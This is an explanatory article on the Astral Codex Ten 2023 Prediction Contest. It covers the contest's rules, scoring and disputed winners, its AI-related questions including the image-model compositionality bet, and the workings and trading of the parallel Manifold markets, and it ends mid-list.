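# The Astral Codex Ten 2023 Prediction Contest and Its Manifold Markets

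## How did the contest work, and who took part?

In the Astral Codex Ten 2023 Prediction Contest, readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten gave probabilities for fifty events that might happen in 2023. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, announced the contest in December 2022, collected entries through a Google Form and published the results in 2024. Two forecasting sites, Manifold and Metaculus, mirrored the questions so that Alexander could compare their forecasts with those of his readers. Manifold's users trade with play money on whether an event will happen, and the market price serves as a forecast. Metaculus combines the probabilities its users state, without any trading.

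Alexander had made predictions about the coming year every winter, and other bloggers and forecasters had joined him. For 2022, he and two graduate students, Sam Marks and Eric Neyman, turned this into a contest. Alexander reported on Astral Codex Ten (2023) that 508 people gave probabilities for 71 yes-or-no questions, such as whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The simple average of all 508 people's answers scored at the 84th percentile of entrants. The average of the answers from twelve superforecasters (people recognised for accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) scored at the 97th, and prediction market prices scored at the 99.5th, ahead of all but two entrants.

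Alexander thought the comparison with markets was unfair, because entrants could spend no more than five minutes on a question while traders could take as long as they wanted. Marks and Neyman objected that the markets were also at a disadvantage, because most of the prices came from Manifold markets with fewer than ten participants, on a site only a few months old. For 2023, Alexander added a track for people who wanted to do more research, hoping it would give a fairer test.

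### Rules and dates

In Astral Codex Ten's *2023 Prediction Contest*, Alexander described two uses for the new question set. Anyone could use it as a common standard for comparing forecasters and forecasting sites, and he could match people's accuracy with their answers to his reader survey to see whether any personality traits go with good forecasting. Metaculus adopted the idea of a common standard in *Announcing the ACX 2023 Prediction Contest!* (2022) and invited people to forecast on both Astral Codex Ten and Metaculus.

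Entrants answered a few demographic questions and then gave each event a chance between 1 and 99 percent. They chose between two tracks:

- In Blind Mode they could not look at prediction markets or at anyone else's answers, and they could research each question for five minutes at most. Alexander expected the form to take thirty to sixty minutes. This track closed on January 10, 2023.
- In Full Mode they could use any source for as long as they liked, including market prices and the published Blind Mode answers. This track closed on February 1.

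A person could enter Blind Mode and later submit a second set of answers in Full Mode. If an event happened before a track closed, Alexander would drop that question from the track to avoid penalising people who had answered early.

Entrants had to answer at least a quarter of the questions and could leave the rest blank. Alexander promised an average score for each skipped question, whereas in 2022 a blank had defaulted to his own forecast. He planned at least four prizes of $500: one for the winner of each track, one for the best Blind Mode entrant among those who answered many questions, and one for a participant drawn at random.

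Contestants had to enter through the Google Form. According to Metaculus' *ACX 2023 Prediction Contest* (2022), a forecast made on Metaculus alone did not qualify, and Alexander had the final say on how every question resolved. Metaculus also hid its users' combined forecasts until January 10, so Blind Mode entrants could not look at them before then. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten asked how Alexander would stop people from researching for too long or looking at Manifold. The rules contained no check on either, so Blind Mode depended on entrants' honesty.

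### From Blind Mode to Full Mode

When Blind Mode closed, Alexander removed the names from the entries and posted a spreadsheet of each entrant's probabilities for the fifty questions. Many entrants had also filled in the reader survey, and he included their answers if they had given permission. Full Mode entrants could download the file and use it however they liked. On Astral Codex Ten, he suggested taking a plain average, giving double weight to people with PhDs, or leaving out all Australians. Full Mode entrants submitted their fifty new probabilities on the same kind of form, with a short description of their strategy.

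They could also use market prices as a starting point. Copying the prices outright would gain them nothing, because the sites' operators would submit their own forecasts and Alexander would credit any win to the operators.

The survey data made the file more useful but also made entrants easier to identify. Readers on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that anyone who knew a small local meetup group could pick out its members, and that many of the survey questions were very personal. One reader noticed that the file had at first listed entrants' home states but later omitted them.

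### The entrants

Blind Mode drew 3,295 entries and Full Mode drew 460, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024). These add up to 3,755, but later in the same post Alexander gives the total as 4,215. The larger figure is too high by exactly 460, the number of Full Mode entries, and Alexander did not explain the difference. A volunteer who offered to send everyone their score mentioned 3,700 emails, which fits the smaller total. Percentiles hardly change whichever total is used. The number of participants must be lower than both figures because some people entered both modes, including the superforecaster Peter Wildeford, who has a rank in each.

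The entrants included 56 superforecasters and five of the top fifteen scorers from 2022. The rest were mostly readers of one blog who had volunteered an hour. Among entrants who had shared their politics, one reader counted 707 on the left and 341 on the right, grouping libertarians with the right. Another reader calculated that 51% of participants answered all fifty questions. A percentile in this contest is therefore a rank among interested amateurs and a small number of experts, and is weak evidence of how someone would compare with the general public or with professional analysts.

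### Scoring

Alexander did not fix the scoring rule in advance. The entry form specified only a "proper scoring rule, probably Brier score". One reader objected that people who assumed different rules would in effect be playing different games.

The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best score on average by stating what they believe. If you believe an event has an 80% chance and say so, you can expect a Brier score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If you say 90% instead, you can expect 0.17, which is worse.

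Neyman did the scoring in early 2024 and used a different rule. Alexander called it "the Metaculus scoring function" and linked to a help page, Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, that describes several. All of them build on the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The one that most likely applies here is the peer score, which compares a forecaster's log score with everyone else's:

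peer score = 100 × (your log score − the average log score of the other forecasters)

Higher scores are better. Say you give an event an 80% chance and the only other forecaster gives it 60%. If the event happens, your peer score is 100 × (ln 0.8 − ln 0.6), or about +29. If it doesn't, the score uses the chances you each gave to that outcome, 20% and 40%, and you get 100 × (ln 0.2 − ln 0.4), or about −69. The other forecaster gets the same numbers with the signs reversed, since peer scores on a question always add up to zero. Your average score would be positive only if the event's true chance were above roughly 71%.

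Neyman's scoring rule evidently compared forecasters with one another, as the peer score does. Readers on Astral Codex Ten noticed that the link was ambiguous, and one asked whether Neyman had used the new peer score, apparently without getting an answer. The results rule out the baseline score, which measures a forecast against chance and so gives exactly 0 to anyone who answers 50% throughout. Alexander put the median entrant at 0. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 319* he added, as a correction, that the median entrant had beaten 50% on everything while the mean had done worse. Answering 50% throughout must then have scored below 0, which is impossible under the baseline score.

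Metaculus had two rules of that kind, the relative score and the newer peer score. The relative score compares a forecast with the median forecast, so it fits Alexander's remark that the median entrant scored 0 by definition better than the peer score, which puts the mean at 0. Still, the rule used was probably the peer score, because Metaculus had switched to baseline and peer scores in November 2023, a few months before Neyman did his work, and it ranked entrants by the sum of their peer scores when it took over the contest for 2024. Which rule was used hardly matters for comparing two people who answered the same questions, because either one subtracts practically the same amount from both log scores and leaves their order unchanged.

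The move away from the Brier score matters more, because log scores punish confident mistakes much harder. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who goes from 50% to 99% on a question gains 0.25 if the event happens and loses 0.73 if it does not, so about three successes offset one failure. Under the log score, the gain is 0.68 and the loss is 3.91, so it takes nearly six. Metaculus prefers log scores for this reason, since it cares about forecasts of rare and extreme events. The effect was plain in the contest scores listed in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 322*, which ran from 0.275 at the top to −2.185 at the bottom (apparently without the factor of 100). A few very confident errors could ruin an otherwise decent entry, and nobody who entered could have known that the penalty would be so steep.

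### Playing to win

Before the contest had properly begun, many readers saw that its main prizes could encourage overconfidence. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their highest expected score when they report what they believe. But the main prizes went to whoever came first, so for an entrant who wanted only to win, finishing last was no worse than finishing second. In an example from Metaculus, a forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance can expect a baseline score of +28 by saying 80%, but only +21 by saying 90%. If the event happens, however, the 90% forecast earns +85 and the 80% forecast earns +68. An entrant with little hope of winning by accuracy alone could exaggerate in this way on many questions and hope to be lucky on most of them.

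The usual reply was that fifty questions are too many for this to work well. Someone who answers with 99% confidence throughout will almost surely get several questions badly wrong, and a few thousand entrants are far too few for one of them to succeed by luck. One commenter analyzed a simplified contest in which everyone predicts fair coin flips and only the best score wins. With P players, the best strategy is to be certain about roughly log₂ P of the flips and say 50% on the rest. For 3,000 players and fifty flips, that means being certain about roughly a dozen. Log scoring lowers the number a little. In a real contest, a lucky guesser also has to beat people who know more.

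The coin-flip model treats the questions as independent, but real questions are correlated. Ryan Kupyn, who won in 2022, said he had tried to maximise his chance of winning. He thought people were underrating the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, and that an invasion would also push inflation and asset prices away from what most people expected. He therefore moved several answers further than he would have for each one alone. He wrote that he would probably have done much worse than the average entrant if Russia had not invaded. Zach Stein-Perlman, who came eighth that year, used his pseudonym to announce that he was being overconfident on purpose.

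Having many questions weakens the objection that rewarding the top places encourages overconfidence, but doesn't remove it. Overconfidence on every question is a poor strategy, but a contestant can still gain from one well-chosen bet spread over several related questions, and the 2023 list again had several about the same war. Metaculus acknowledged the problem in 2024, when it offered fixed prizes for the top five places and noted that these differed from its usual prizes, which it designs to fit proper scoring. First place is affected most, because the winner is someone who was good, lucky and perhaps a bit reckless, and one year's results aren't enough to tell how much each contributed.

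### Two lists of winners

A few weeks after the results came out, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 320* that he and his helpers had found an ambiguity in the scoring criteria while preparing to send people their scores. One way of calculating the scores gave the winners he had already announced, but another gave a largely different list, so the contest had a second set of winners. Some people from the original post moved up. Wildeford went from 12th to 2nd in Full Mode, where Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute took first place, and a product manager named Adam went from 8th to 1st in Blind Mode.

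Alexander did not say what the ambiguity was, but Adam's rise strongly suggests that it concerned skipped questions. In the original results, he had won the prize for the best score among people who answered all fifty questions, so each of the seven entrants above him must have skipped at least one. About half of the field answered everything, so if skipping had made no difference, the chance that the top seven would all be skippers was less than one in a hundred. The original Blind Mode winner, who entered as Small Singapore, later confirmed in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 323* that he had skipped the questions he had no prior information about.

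The two calculations most likely treated blanks differently. For instance, the first may have averaged each person's scores over only the questions they answered, while the second may have used a total or an average over all fifty. An entrant who answered twenty questions with an average peer score of +20 would rank above one who answered all fifty with an average of +15 if judged by those averages, but would lose by 750 to 400 if judged by totals.

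Alexander promised an average score for questions left blank, which suggests that the contest used total peer scores, since a peer score of 0 is average. Scoring this way would have made skipping questions unattractive. In December 2022, a reader warned that a few wild answers could lower the average on a question so much that answering 50% would be safer than leaving it blank. This proved right over the whole set of questions, as answering 50% on everything beat the mean.

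The 2022 results had also been disputed. A participant showed that Alexander's team had ruled wrongly on some outcomes, and Alexander gave prizes to the winners under either set of rulings, so seven people shared the top five places. The 2023 dispute was about how to calculate the scores rather than how the questions had turned out, and it changed the winner of both tracks. Metaculus has since settled this for its own tournaments. Under the current version of its *Scores FAQ*, forecasters rank by the sum of their peer scores and get 0 for any question they skip.

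## What did the fifty questions ask, and how did the AI questions turn out?

Alexander designed the fifty questions with staff from Metaculus and other forecasters. Manifold listed them under numbers that follow their subjects fairly closely:

- Questions 1 to 14 covered war and world politics. They asked, for example, whether Vladimir Putin would still be president of Russia at the end of the year and whether China would launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan.
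- Questions 15 to 26 covered American politics, apart from two on Britain. Entrants had to say whether Donald Trump would face criminal charges, whether the Supreme Court would rule against affirmative action and whether Rishi Sunak would remain prime minister.
- Questions 27 to 29 were about Twitter, including whether Elon Musk would still own it and whether its net income would rise.
- Questions 30 to 38 covered the economy and cryptocurrency. One asked whether the S&P 500 stock index would go up, and another whether Tether, a cryptocurrency meant to stay at one dollar, would lose its peg.
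- Questions 39 to 50 covered technology and health, such as whether a US shop or restaurant would sell cultured meat for under $30 and whether the World Health Organization would declare a new global emergency. Six of these twelve were about AI.

One reader on Astral Codex Ten complained that most of the questions suited the interests of the Bay Area rationalists, a community that includes many of the blog's readers. The reader argued that people who followed SpaceX and OpenAI press releases, or who knew how stablecoins like Tether should work, could do well without being good forecasters in general. If users of the rationalist site LessWrong scored well, this might only mean that they keep up with the topics they like to discuss. "Most" is too strong, since 26 of the fifty questions were about politics and war, but sixteen were about Twitter, cryptocurrency or new technology, which is enough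 to distort comparisons between groups.

### The biggest surprises

Alexander measured how surprising each outcome was in two ways. The first was the average score on the question, which is low when many entrants gave a small chance to what happened. The second was the correlation between entrants' scores on that question and their overall scores. This is normally positive, because people who forecast well overall should also do well on any one question. A negative correlation meant that the weaker forecasters had done better. Alexander explained on Astral Codex Ten that good forecasters will say a particular person won't win the lottery, so if that person happens to win, the good forecasters will score worse than people who guessed carelessly.

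By both measures, entrants were very surprised that Bitcoin ended the year above $30,000. It began 2023 at around $16,500 and finished at about $43,000. The better forecasters were more likely than the others to expect a rise, but less likely to expect such a large one. Even in mid-February, when Bitcoin had reached about $24,500, Manifold's price for this question was only 23%.

Alexander also listed as surprises the fast drop in inflation, Joe Biden's persistently low approval rating and the failure of SpaceX's Starship rocket to reach orbit. The least surprising outcome was that nobody used a nuclear weapon. The inflation question asked whether the 2023 figure would be above 4%. Manifold's traders gave this about a 27% chance by mid-February, so they expected much of the fall that surprised the contest's entrants. The Starship question asked whether the rocket would complete an orbit,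 and a reader had pointed out in December 2022 that SpaceX planned to stop its first test flight just short of one. An entrant could expect a successful flight and still have good reason to answer no.

Neither measure captures surprise exactly. Peer scores on a question add up to zero, so the averages in the first measure must come from some other score, perhaps the plain log score. A reader on Astral Codex Ten objected that average log scores do not rank questions in the same order as average probabilities. If every entrant gives the correct answer to one question a 50% chance, the average log score is ln 0.5, or −0.69. If half of the entrants give the correct answer to another question 99% and the other half give it 3%, the average probability is slightly higher, at 51%, but the average log score is much lower, at −1.76. A low average score can mean that up to half of the entrants were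 confidently wrong, even if the crowd as a whole was no more surprised.

The correlation can be misleading, because it also turns negative when the likely outcome happens but good forecasters were less sure of it than weaker ones. Readers thought this might explain the results for three cities in Ukraine. On average, entrants gave a 33% chance that Russia would capture Zaporizhzhia, 44% that Ukraine would capture Luhansk and 34% that it would capture Sevastopol. None of the cities changed hands, but in Alexander's table the weaker forecasters did better on all three. One reader recalculated the figures from another table, found the opposite, and suggested that Alexander's numbers might come from Full Mode.

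The same reader calculated that entrants' answers implied roughly an 80% chance that one side would take a city from the other, assuming the two sides would not both do so. So the static front was a considerable surprise, although Alexander did not list it as one. Some entrants may have confused the city of Zaporizhzhia, which Ukraine held, with the surrounding region, much of which Russia held.

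### Five questions about AI

The table shows Manifold's prices for the six AI questions in mid-February 2023, about two weeks after the contest closed. One trader had just moved each price by betting on the question, so the table also gives the size of each bet in mana (M), Manifold's play money. Before these bets, the prices were lower than shown for questions 39, 49 and 50, and higher for the others.

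| Question | Manifold price | Bet just before | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39. OpenAI releases GPT-4 | 91% | M500 on yes | Yes |
| 41. An image model wins Alexander's bet | about 71% | M270 on no | No |
| 45. Self-driving taxi from Oakland to San Francisco | 21% | M250 on no | No |
| 47. Harmful deepfake makes the front page | 39% | M200 on no | Yes |
| 49. AI wins a programming competition | 42% | M100 on yes | No |
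| 50. "DALL-E, but for videos" | 85% | M1,000 on yes | Yes |

Three of these six events happened. Following AI closely may have helped with some of the questions, but anyone who expected fast progress everywhere would have been wrong on the other three.

**GPT-4.** Question 39 used a lenient definition of releasing GPT-4, the successor to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. OpenAI only had to publish a paper or web page that treated the model as released or complete, show some examples of what it could do, and offer some outsiders access within a reasonable time. A model with a different name would have counted if it improved on GPT-3 about as much as GPT-3 had improved on GPT-2. OpenAI released GPT-4 under that name in March 2023, and the Metaculus question *In 2023 will OpenAI release GPT-4?* resolved yes.

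**Self-driving taxis.** Question 45 asked whether an ordinary person could take a self-driving taxi from Oakland to San Francisco at rush hour on January 1, 2024. In August 2023, California allowed Cruise and Waymo to run paid driverless taxis in San Francisco around the clock, according to Scientific American's *‘Robo-Taxi Takeover’ Hits Speed Bumps* (2023). In October, the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of the company's cars ran over a pedestrian whom another car had already hit. The August permits were for San Francisco, while the question required a trip across the bay. Metaculus' *On January 1, 2024, will an ordinary person be able to take…* (2022) resolved no, with a closing forecast of 1%.

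The contest defined a deepfake as a sophisticated AI-generated image, video or audio recording meant to mislead. Question 47 would resolve yes only if a deepfake made the front page of a major news source and harmed someone. Losing money counted as harm, and so did being genuinely upset, if the person could be named. The harm had to come directly from the victim believing the deepfake.

This last condition excluded some obvious cases. In one reader's example, Alice fakes a video of Bob committing a crime, and a court convicts him. Bob is clearly the victim, but he never believed the video. Another reader thought a 2022 deepfake of Volodymyr Zelenskyy telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender might already have met the criteria, since it had probably upset someone.

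In mid-February, Metaculus users gave question 47 about 35%, close to Manifold's 39%. The Metaculus question *In 2023 will a successful deepfake attempt causing real damage make the…* (2022) resolved yes in March 2024. Its closing forecast was only 75%, which suggests that many forecasters still doubted the answer after the year's news was out. A trader who had followed the question all year could not tell which story had led to the yes resolution, or who had been harmed.

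**Programming.** Question 49 would resolve yes if a major news source reported that an AI had won the top prize in a programming competition with at least two other good participants. "Good" meant better than the average employee of a big technology company, and a competition with at least 25 participants qualified automatically unless it deliberately excluded skilled people. An AI company could sponsor the event if people generally considered it fair. Manifold's probability of 42% proved much too optimistic, and Metaculus' *In 2023 will AI win a programming competition?* resolved no. AI systems have since overtaken the best human competitors. In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, one more than the best human team.

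**Video.** Question 50 was whether anyone would release "DALL-E, but for videos". DALL-E is OpenAI's image generator. The videos had to last at least ten seconds but did not have to be good. In February, Metaculus users put the chance in the low 90s, somewhat higher than Manifold's traders did. The question resolved yes.

The question required a release, though one entrant had complained that the answer was already yes in 2022 because Google had a text-to-video model, Imagen Video, and Meta had a similar one. Justine Moore, a partner at the investment firm a16z, wrote in *Why 2023 Was AI Video's Breakout Year* (2024) that no public text-to-video model existed at the start of 2023 and that dozens of products were in use by the end. Moore added that most of them made clips of only three to four seconds, so the ten-second minimum was harder to meet than the release requirement.

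Video generation is now far beyond this standard. A computer scientist wrote in Fortune (2025) that ordinary people could no longer tell synthetic media from real recordings. OpenAI has since decided to discontinue its video app, Sora.

### The bet on image models

Question 41 was about a bet that Alexander made in June 2022, shortly after OpenAI released DALL-E 2. The model made attractive pictures but often mixed up the details. Given a prompt describing an astronaut and a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Researchers call the missing ability compositionality, which roughly means combining parts correctly into a whole.

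Alexander expected somewhat better models to fix this soon. A commenter called Vitor disagreed, arguing that getting such prompts right takes an internal model of the world, which these systems lacked. As Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* recounts, they bet $100 on whether an image model could handle at least three of five scenes by June 2025:

1. a woman in a library, shown in stained glass, with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its mouth
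2. a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, painted in oils
3. digital art of a child riding through a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
4. a 3D render of an astronaut in space, holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
5. pixel art of a farmer holding a red basketball in a cathedral

The model would get ten tries at each scene, and one had to be correct in every detail. If the two disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide. They later allowed robots to replace the people, because some models refused to draw humans.

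Alexander declared victory three months later in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He thought Google's Imagen had succeeded with the cat, the llama and the basketball, though he did not claim that it had fully mastered compositionality. Many commenters disagreed, and Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge AI asked ten of his human evaluators to judge the pictures.

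Only the cat clearly passed, with nine of the ten evaluators approving the best image. They split five to five on the llama, because some of them did not think the globe on its rear was a bell. None of them thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer or was in a cathedral, and most of the balls looked orange. When other evaluators tried to guess the prompts from the pictures, nobody mentioned lipstick on the fox or a bell on the llama's tail. Alexander accepted the result and left the bet open.

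The contest question was whether a model would win the bet in 2023 "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction". Chen tested DALL-E 3 and Midjourney in January 2024, generating ten images per prompt with each model and having five evaluators rate them. According to Surge AI, all fifty Midjourney images failed. DALL-E 3 succeeded with the cat in nine images out of ten and with the farmer in two, but failed every time on the llama, the raven and the astronaut. It therefore succeeded on two of the five scenes, and winning the bet required three.

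Two of the astronaut images came close. Chen showed them to people who write image prompts for a living and asked them to describe what they saw. Some said the fox in one picture was floating beside the astronaut, and in the other they saw a cherry or a tongue instead of lipstick. This was a sensible check, because people who already know the prompt tend to see what they expect.

Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 311* that the image generators were "not quite there", and the question resolved no. Forecasters had expected yes, with Manifold's price at 62% and the closing forecast on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) at 90%. Some traders were furious with Chen, but he had no obvious bias against AI. Surge AI still expected Alexander to win by 2025.

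By December 2024, Google's Imagen 3 could probably have won the bet. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* found its pictures fairly convincing but warned that Chen was a very strict grader. Alexander counted three successes out of five. He could not reach Chen for a ruling, so he waited for the deadline. On June 1, 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, accepting the ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

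Alexander took this as support for his view that human understanding is also pattern-matching, only with deeper patterns. A day later, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed that Alexander had won but denied that image models had mastered compositionality. The five prompts had been public for three years, so they could have been in the training data, and a company can create extra data to fix a known problem. Marcus asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, and it failed four times in a row. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

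Memorising the prompts cannot fully explain the improvement, because Marcus reported that GPT-4o also correctly drew a scene that was not among the bet's prompts, in which a scientist in a nightclub held a blue frisbee with a red basketball balanced on it. But Alexander's post supports Marcus on the larger claim, since GPT-4o also failed when Alexander asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a given headline and a raven holding a key. The bet showed that models had become much better at combining a few objects, but not how many they could handle.

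Image models can now handle more complex scenes. In April 2026, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) shared a picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a police car chases a pelican on a bicycle, while an astronaut rides the pelican and a horse rides the astronaut. One picture that he chose to share cannot show how often the model gets such scenes right.

### Forecasting the judge

An entrant on Astral Codex Ten said that for seven questions (5, 38, 41, 43, 47, 49 and 50), most of the uncertainty was about how the judge would rule. Four of the seven were about AI. Manifold's closing prices are a rough test of this claim, because a price should end near 0% or 100% if events have clearly settled the question.

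Three of the seven ended that way. A lasting ceasefire in Ukraine (5) closed at 1%, a big technology company accepting cryptocurrency (38) at 2%, and an AI winning a programming competition (49) at 3%. Video generation (50) closed at 95% and the deepfake question (47) at 90%. Traders were least sure of the ruling on the image bet, which closed at 62%. Question 43, on whether a new COVID variant would escape vaccines, also depended on interpretation, because variants already in circulation arguably qualified.

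The complaint therefore holds best for the image bet and the deepfake question. Closing prices understate the problem somewhat, because entrants had to answer a year earlier, when they could not know whether a borderline case would come up. On the image bet, however, entrants could see how strict Chen was by reading his 2022 verdict on Imagen. The trader who bet M270 on no in February did so for this reason.

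Some questions that the entrant did not name also ended in doubt because of missing or disputed data. The question on confirmed COVID cases in China closed at 17%, and the one on Twitter's daily users closed at 16%. Before the contest began, a reader had asked whether Twitter would keep publishing its user numbers, since as a private company it no longer had to.

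## How did the Manifold markets work, and what did they add?

Manifold ran a parallel set of yes-or-no markets on Alexander's questions, which an account called ACX Bot posted. Before Alexander announced the contest on Astral Codex Ten, Manifold had agreed to use his questions. In the announcement, he thanked people from Manifold, Metaculus and the effective altruism forecasting community for help with questions and plans. He mentioned in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* that ACX Bot had earlier copied all of his 2022 predictions onto Manifold.

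Trading in these markets did not enter anyone in the contest, so a trader could make mana on all fifty questions and still have no contest rank. Contestants did not need a Manifold account to win.

### From trades to a probability

According to an older version of Manifold's FAQ, new users got 500 mana (M500) free and could buy more at M100 to the dollar. They could not turn mana back into cash, but they could have Manifold donate it to charity at the same rate. Users bet by buying shares. A YES share paid M1 if the event happened, and a NO share paid M1 if it did not. A YES price of M0.75 implied a 75% chance, so anyone who thought the event was more likely than that could expect to profit by buying YES shares.

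On an ordinary exchange, a buyer needs a seller. Manifold's automated market maker is a formula that always offers to trade, using a pool of YES and NO shares. Manifold's *Guide to Market Types* gives the rule for yes-or-no markets created after March 15, 2022: each trade must leave the weighted geometric mean of the pool unchanged. With y YES shares and n NO shares in the pool, this means

y^p × n^(1 − p) = constant

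The weight p is the probability at which the creator starts the market. The current probability is

probability = p × n / (p × n + (1 − p) × y)

With equal weights (p = 0.5), the YES price is n / (n + y), and the rule keeps y × n constant. Suppose such a pool holds 1,000 shares of each kind, so the price is 50%, and a trader bets M250 on YES.

1. The market maker turns the M250 into 250 YES shares and 250 NO shares. It can always do this, because one YES share and one NO share together pay exactly M1.
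2. All of these shares go into the pool, which now holds 1,250 of each.
3. The trader receives enough YES shares to bring the product back to 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000. Since 1,000,000 / 1,250 = 800, the pool keeps 800 YES shares and the trader gets 450.
4. The new probability is 1,250 / (1,250 + 800), or about 61%.

The trader has paid about M0.56 per share, which is between the old price and the new one. If the event happens, the 450 shares pay M450, for a profit of M200. If it doesn't, the trader loses M250. Someone who believes the chance is 61% should stop here, because the next share would cost more than it is worth, but someone who believes it is 70% should keep buying until they have spent about M530 in total. Traders with enough mana therefore push the price towards what they believe.

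This example leaves out fees. The 2022 guide lists a fee that would have been about M10 on this bet, but the later FAQ does not mention it.

A bet moves the price less in a larger pool. If the pool held only 100 shares of each kind, the same M250 would push the price from 50% to 92%. With 10,000 of each, the price would rise to just over 51%. Manifold added mana to the pools as more people traded, so popular markets became harder to move.

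The formula was probably still in use when the contest began, because Manifold (2022) described a possible successor as a draft idea that it had not implemented by December 21, 2022. The open-source library *prediction_market* (Docs.rs) copies Manifold's mechanism and also begins by turning the bet into equal numbers of YES and NO shares.

### Limit orders and locked-up mana

Traders could also set a price in advance with a limit order. In an example from Manifold's FAQ, a trader who thinks there is at most a 30% chance that humans will reach Mars before 2030 places an order to buy NO at 30%. Whenever someone else's bet would push the price above 30%, the order automatically takes the other side, until the mana runs out. A large order can hold a price in place against many small bets.

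Most of the contest questions could not resolve before the end of the year, so a bet could tie up mana for months. This discouraged people from correcting prices that were only slightly wrong. In mid-February 2023, one trader bet M100 that nobody would use a nuclear weapon in war, and earned M4 when the year ended. He thought the price was too high but didn't want to lock up more mana for so little. He later described such prices as "trading at interest rate", meaning that the last few percent reflected the wait for a payout rather than any real chance of the event.

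Manifold tried to reduce this cost with loans. Under the scheme in its FAQ, traders got back 2% of their outstanding bets every day, or half of a bet within about 35 days, and repaid the loans when they sold or the market resolved. If the scheme ran throughout 2023, only about M16 of that M100 would have been tied up on average, so M4 was a decent return. But traders could earn far more elsewhere on the site, which may be why the low prices persisted. So a Manifold price of 2% or 3% could mean that hardly anyone expected the event.

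### How many people traded

Alexander reported on Astral Codex Ten that each market had between 80 and 1,500 participants, with an average of around 150. Accrue's *ACX Bot* gives full-year totals for 38 of the fifty markets, which averaged 307 traders. Even if nobody had traded in the other twelve, the average for all fifty would still be 233. Alexander's 150 may be the figure for a typical market rather than the mean, or he may have counted earlier in the year.

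The market on whether Putin would remain president had the most traders, 1,460, and a volume of M519,000. The market on whether Tether would lose its peg had 257 traders but more than twice the volume, at M1.1 million. That much mana would have cost about $11,000, although volume counts the same mana each time it is traded. The market on whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in war was among the least active, with 153 traders and a volume of M33,000.

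Manifold drew more people than Metaculus on the questions where both counts are available. Its market on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had 355 traders, while Metaculus' *In 2023 will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan?* had 223 forecasters. Its market on an evacuation caused by a nuclear power plant in Ukraine had 152 traders, while Metaculus' *In 2023 will an issue involving a nuclear power plant in Ukraine* had 103 forecasters. The image-model bet drew 187 traders on Manifold and 85 forecasters on Metaculus.

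The number of traders is a poor guide to how many opinions a market price reflects, because people who bet more have more influence on the price. One person with a few hundred mana could outweigh dozens of small traders, whereas an average of stated probabilities counts everyone equally.

### One trader's year

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the bets in the table of AI questions. In mid-February 2023 he went through the contest questions, compared Manifold's prices with the forecasts on Metaculus, and traded on most of the questions. After the year ended, he worked out how much each position had made. The table shows a few of these positions, and its final column includes any later trades on the same question.

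| Question | First bet | Price after it | Result for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Putin remains president | M500 on yes | 86% | +M179 |
| 7. Nuclear plant in Ukraine forces an evacuation | M500 on no | 32% | +M285 |
| 18. Ron DeSantis is the Republican favourite | M250 on no | 52% | +M553 |
| 23. Trump faces criminal charges | M200 on no | 65% | −M195 |
| 29. Twitter's daily users increase | M100 on yes | 54% | −M330 |

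The nuclear-plant market stood at 40% before his bet, while Metaculus was at 20%. His M500 bet lowered the price by eight points. With equal weights, the formula implies that it bought about 780 NO shares, for a profit of M280 if there was no evacuation. That is close to the M285 he made, and he said most of his profit came from this first bet.

Some of his bets moved the price less. In the market on whether a big technology company would accept cryptocurrency, his M1,000 bet on NO moved the price by only one point. Either the pool was very large or a limit order absorbed most of the bet.

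In *2024 ACX Predictions*, Mowshowitz (2024) counted 30 wins and 12 losses, averaging M185 each, which makes a net profit of about M3,300. The prices he paid implied that he would win about 58% of his bets, but he won 71%. If the prices had been right and the outcomes independent, someone making these bets would do this well about one time in twenty.

The outcomes were probably not independent, though. Mowshowitz did best when he bet against events that already had low probabilities on the market, and none of those events happened. A single upheaval could have caused several of them. He assumed he had been lucky, and thought it might have helped that little happened outside AI that year. His biggest win was M941, more than a quarter of his net profit, on a single question about confirmed COVID cases in China. He had noticed that China had stopped reporting them.

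The markets had some weaknesses. Each question had its own pool, so related prices stayed consistent only if someone traded on the difference. In mid-February, prices implied a 75% chance that Bitcoin would rise over the year and a 23% chance that it would end above $30,000. Together, they implied a 52% chance that it would end between $16,600 and $30,000, which Mowshowitz considered too high for such a volatile asset. He also found that several prices fell too slowly as months passed without the predicted event. But many of his own losses on Manifold came from misreading a question or missing a detail. He lost M182 on whether a big technology company would release an augmented reality headset because he overlooked one that counted.

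### Market prices in Full Mode

For Full Mode entrants, the markets were a free second opinion on all fifty questions. Ezra Karger, who came first in this track in the corrected results, used them as his starting point. Alexander published his description of the method:

- He collected Manifold's prices for the contest questions.
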